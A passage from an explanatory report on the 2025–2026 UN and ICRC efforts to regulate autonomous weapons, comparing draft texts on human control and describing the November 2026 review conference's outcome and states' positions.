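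The expert group's December draft contained part of the ICRC's prohibition on unpredictable weapons. It forbade the use of a weapon whose user cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires "in the circumstances of their use". Under that wording, the commander's munitions might be lawful over the desert and unlawful near a village. The ICRC's prohibition would also apply to the machine itself. A munition that kept learning what to attack would be unlawful everywhere, because wherever it was used, its user could not predict what it would have learned by the second hour.

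The group's drafts never came as close to the ICRC's proposal on weapons that target people. In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC called for a ban on weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents a person. The quoted words closely follow the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that banned such mines. The ICRC found it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which weapons aimed at people would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians, or on soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. It also feared that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire these weapons.

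These reasons concern results and law, although the ICRC's 2021 position also rested on ethics. Leaving out ethics may be good tactics in a forum where several governments wanted no mention of it, but it means the August argument could weaken if the technology improves, as Rosert and Sauer warned.

For the weapons that remain, the ICRC wanted to restrict targets to military objectives "by nature", such as the commander's tanks. It said earlier drafts had included this restriction, and cited the December text as one of them. But the December text refers only to "military objects", which could include a pickup truck while it carries fighters. Under the narrower wording, an army fighting insurgents who travel in ordinary cars could hardly use autonomous weapons against them, since it could attack neither the cars nor the people inside.

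The commander's mission could pass the ICRC's test if she understood the munitions well, kept an operator supervising them and chose a place without civilians. Meeting these conditions would not save the crew at lunch, because the tank triggers the munition. None of the texts requires a human to decide on each killing, and the view that only humans may decide to kill appears less in them than the other views do.

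| Text | Human part | Weapons aimed at people | Closest view |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive (revised 2023) | Appropriate judgement over the use of force | Allowed, after senior review | Delegation under human command, with attention to results |
| Guiding principles (2019) | Responsibility, and some human-machine interaction | No special rule | Delegation under human command |
| UN draft (December 2025) | Human judgement and control, with regard for ethics | No special rule | Delegation under human command, with room for ethical objections |
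| UN report (September 2026) | Control and human judgement | No special rule | Law and results, with delegation under human command |
| ICRC proposal | Control over the effects of each attack; supervision | Prohibited | Protection of the person targeted, with strict limits on delegation |

### The review conference of November 2026

The expert group could only make recommendations, so it asked the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November, to endorse its text and decide what to do next. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a legally binding instrument to prohibit or restrict autonomous weapons. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention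 works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision.

The talks ran through the night and ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The conference gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 the group is to recommend what legal form the instrument should take, which could be a binding protocol to the convention. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the members settled on "develop".

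Russia had explained its position at a preparatory meeting in September. It called human control important for compliance with the law, but wanted each state to choose how to exercise it. It saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and claimed that autonomous weapons could bring large humanitarian advantages. Under this position, Russia could endorse all the wording on control and still decide for itself that a two-hour timer, or a much longer one, was enough. LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site, cites a Guardian report that Russia obstructed tighter limits in November by drawing out the talks. LB.ua also lists Ukraine among the states that supported or would accept a protocol, even though Ukraine's army has strong reasons to want these weapons.

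The United States has also argued that existing law is sufficient, Al-Monitor (2026) reported in a March interview with the expert group's chair. Others told him that new rules are needed because humanitarian law binds states and individuals, not machines. Existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, whatever carries them out. But it does not specify how long a commander may leave munitions searching for targets, and two armies could interpret it in good faith and reach very different answers. Israel had already said in September that it did not want wording that could imply continuous supervision.

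The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement", though António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a treaty before 2027. According to Anews, she told reporters that binding rules were still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Human Rights Watch and the Stop Killer Robots coalition also criticised the result, and the coalition complained that excluding observers from many discussions had kept humanitarian concerns out of them.

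The ICRC reminded governments that 163 states had called for negotiations on an instrument, in a resolution that a UN General Assembly committee approved in October. Other counts from the same months are much lower. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, and Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 that supported a treaty in their statements at the conference. The figures measure different things. More countries belong to the General Assembly than to the convention, and a government can vote for a resolution in New York without committing itself to a particular mandate in Geneva. The resolution shows that most governments want rules, but not that all 163 agree on what a commander should have to do.

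Supporters could take the matter from the convention to the UN General Assembly, where a majority could go ahead despite objections from the United States, Russia and Israel. Anews notes that Stop Killer Robots had named the Assembly as a possible place to start negotiations before the conference. Those three countries would probably not join a resulting treaty. They also stayed out of the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, but it still led many other countries to destroy their stocks. In 2025, however, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave that treaty because they feared a Russian attack, and governments in their position might be slow to give up autonomous weapons that Russia keeps.
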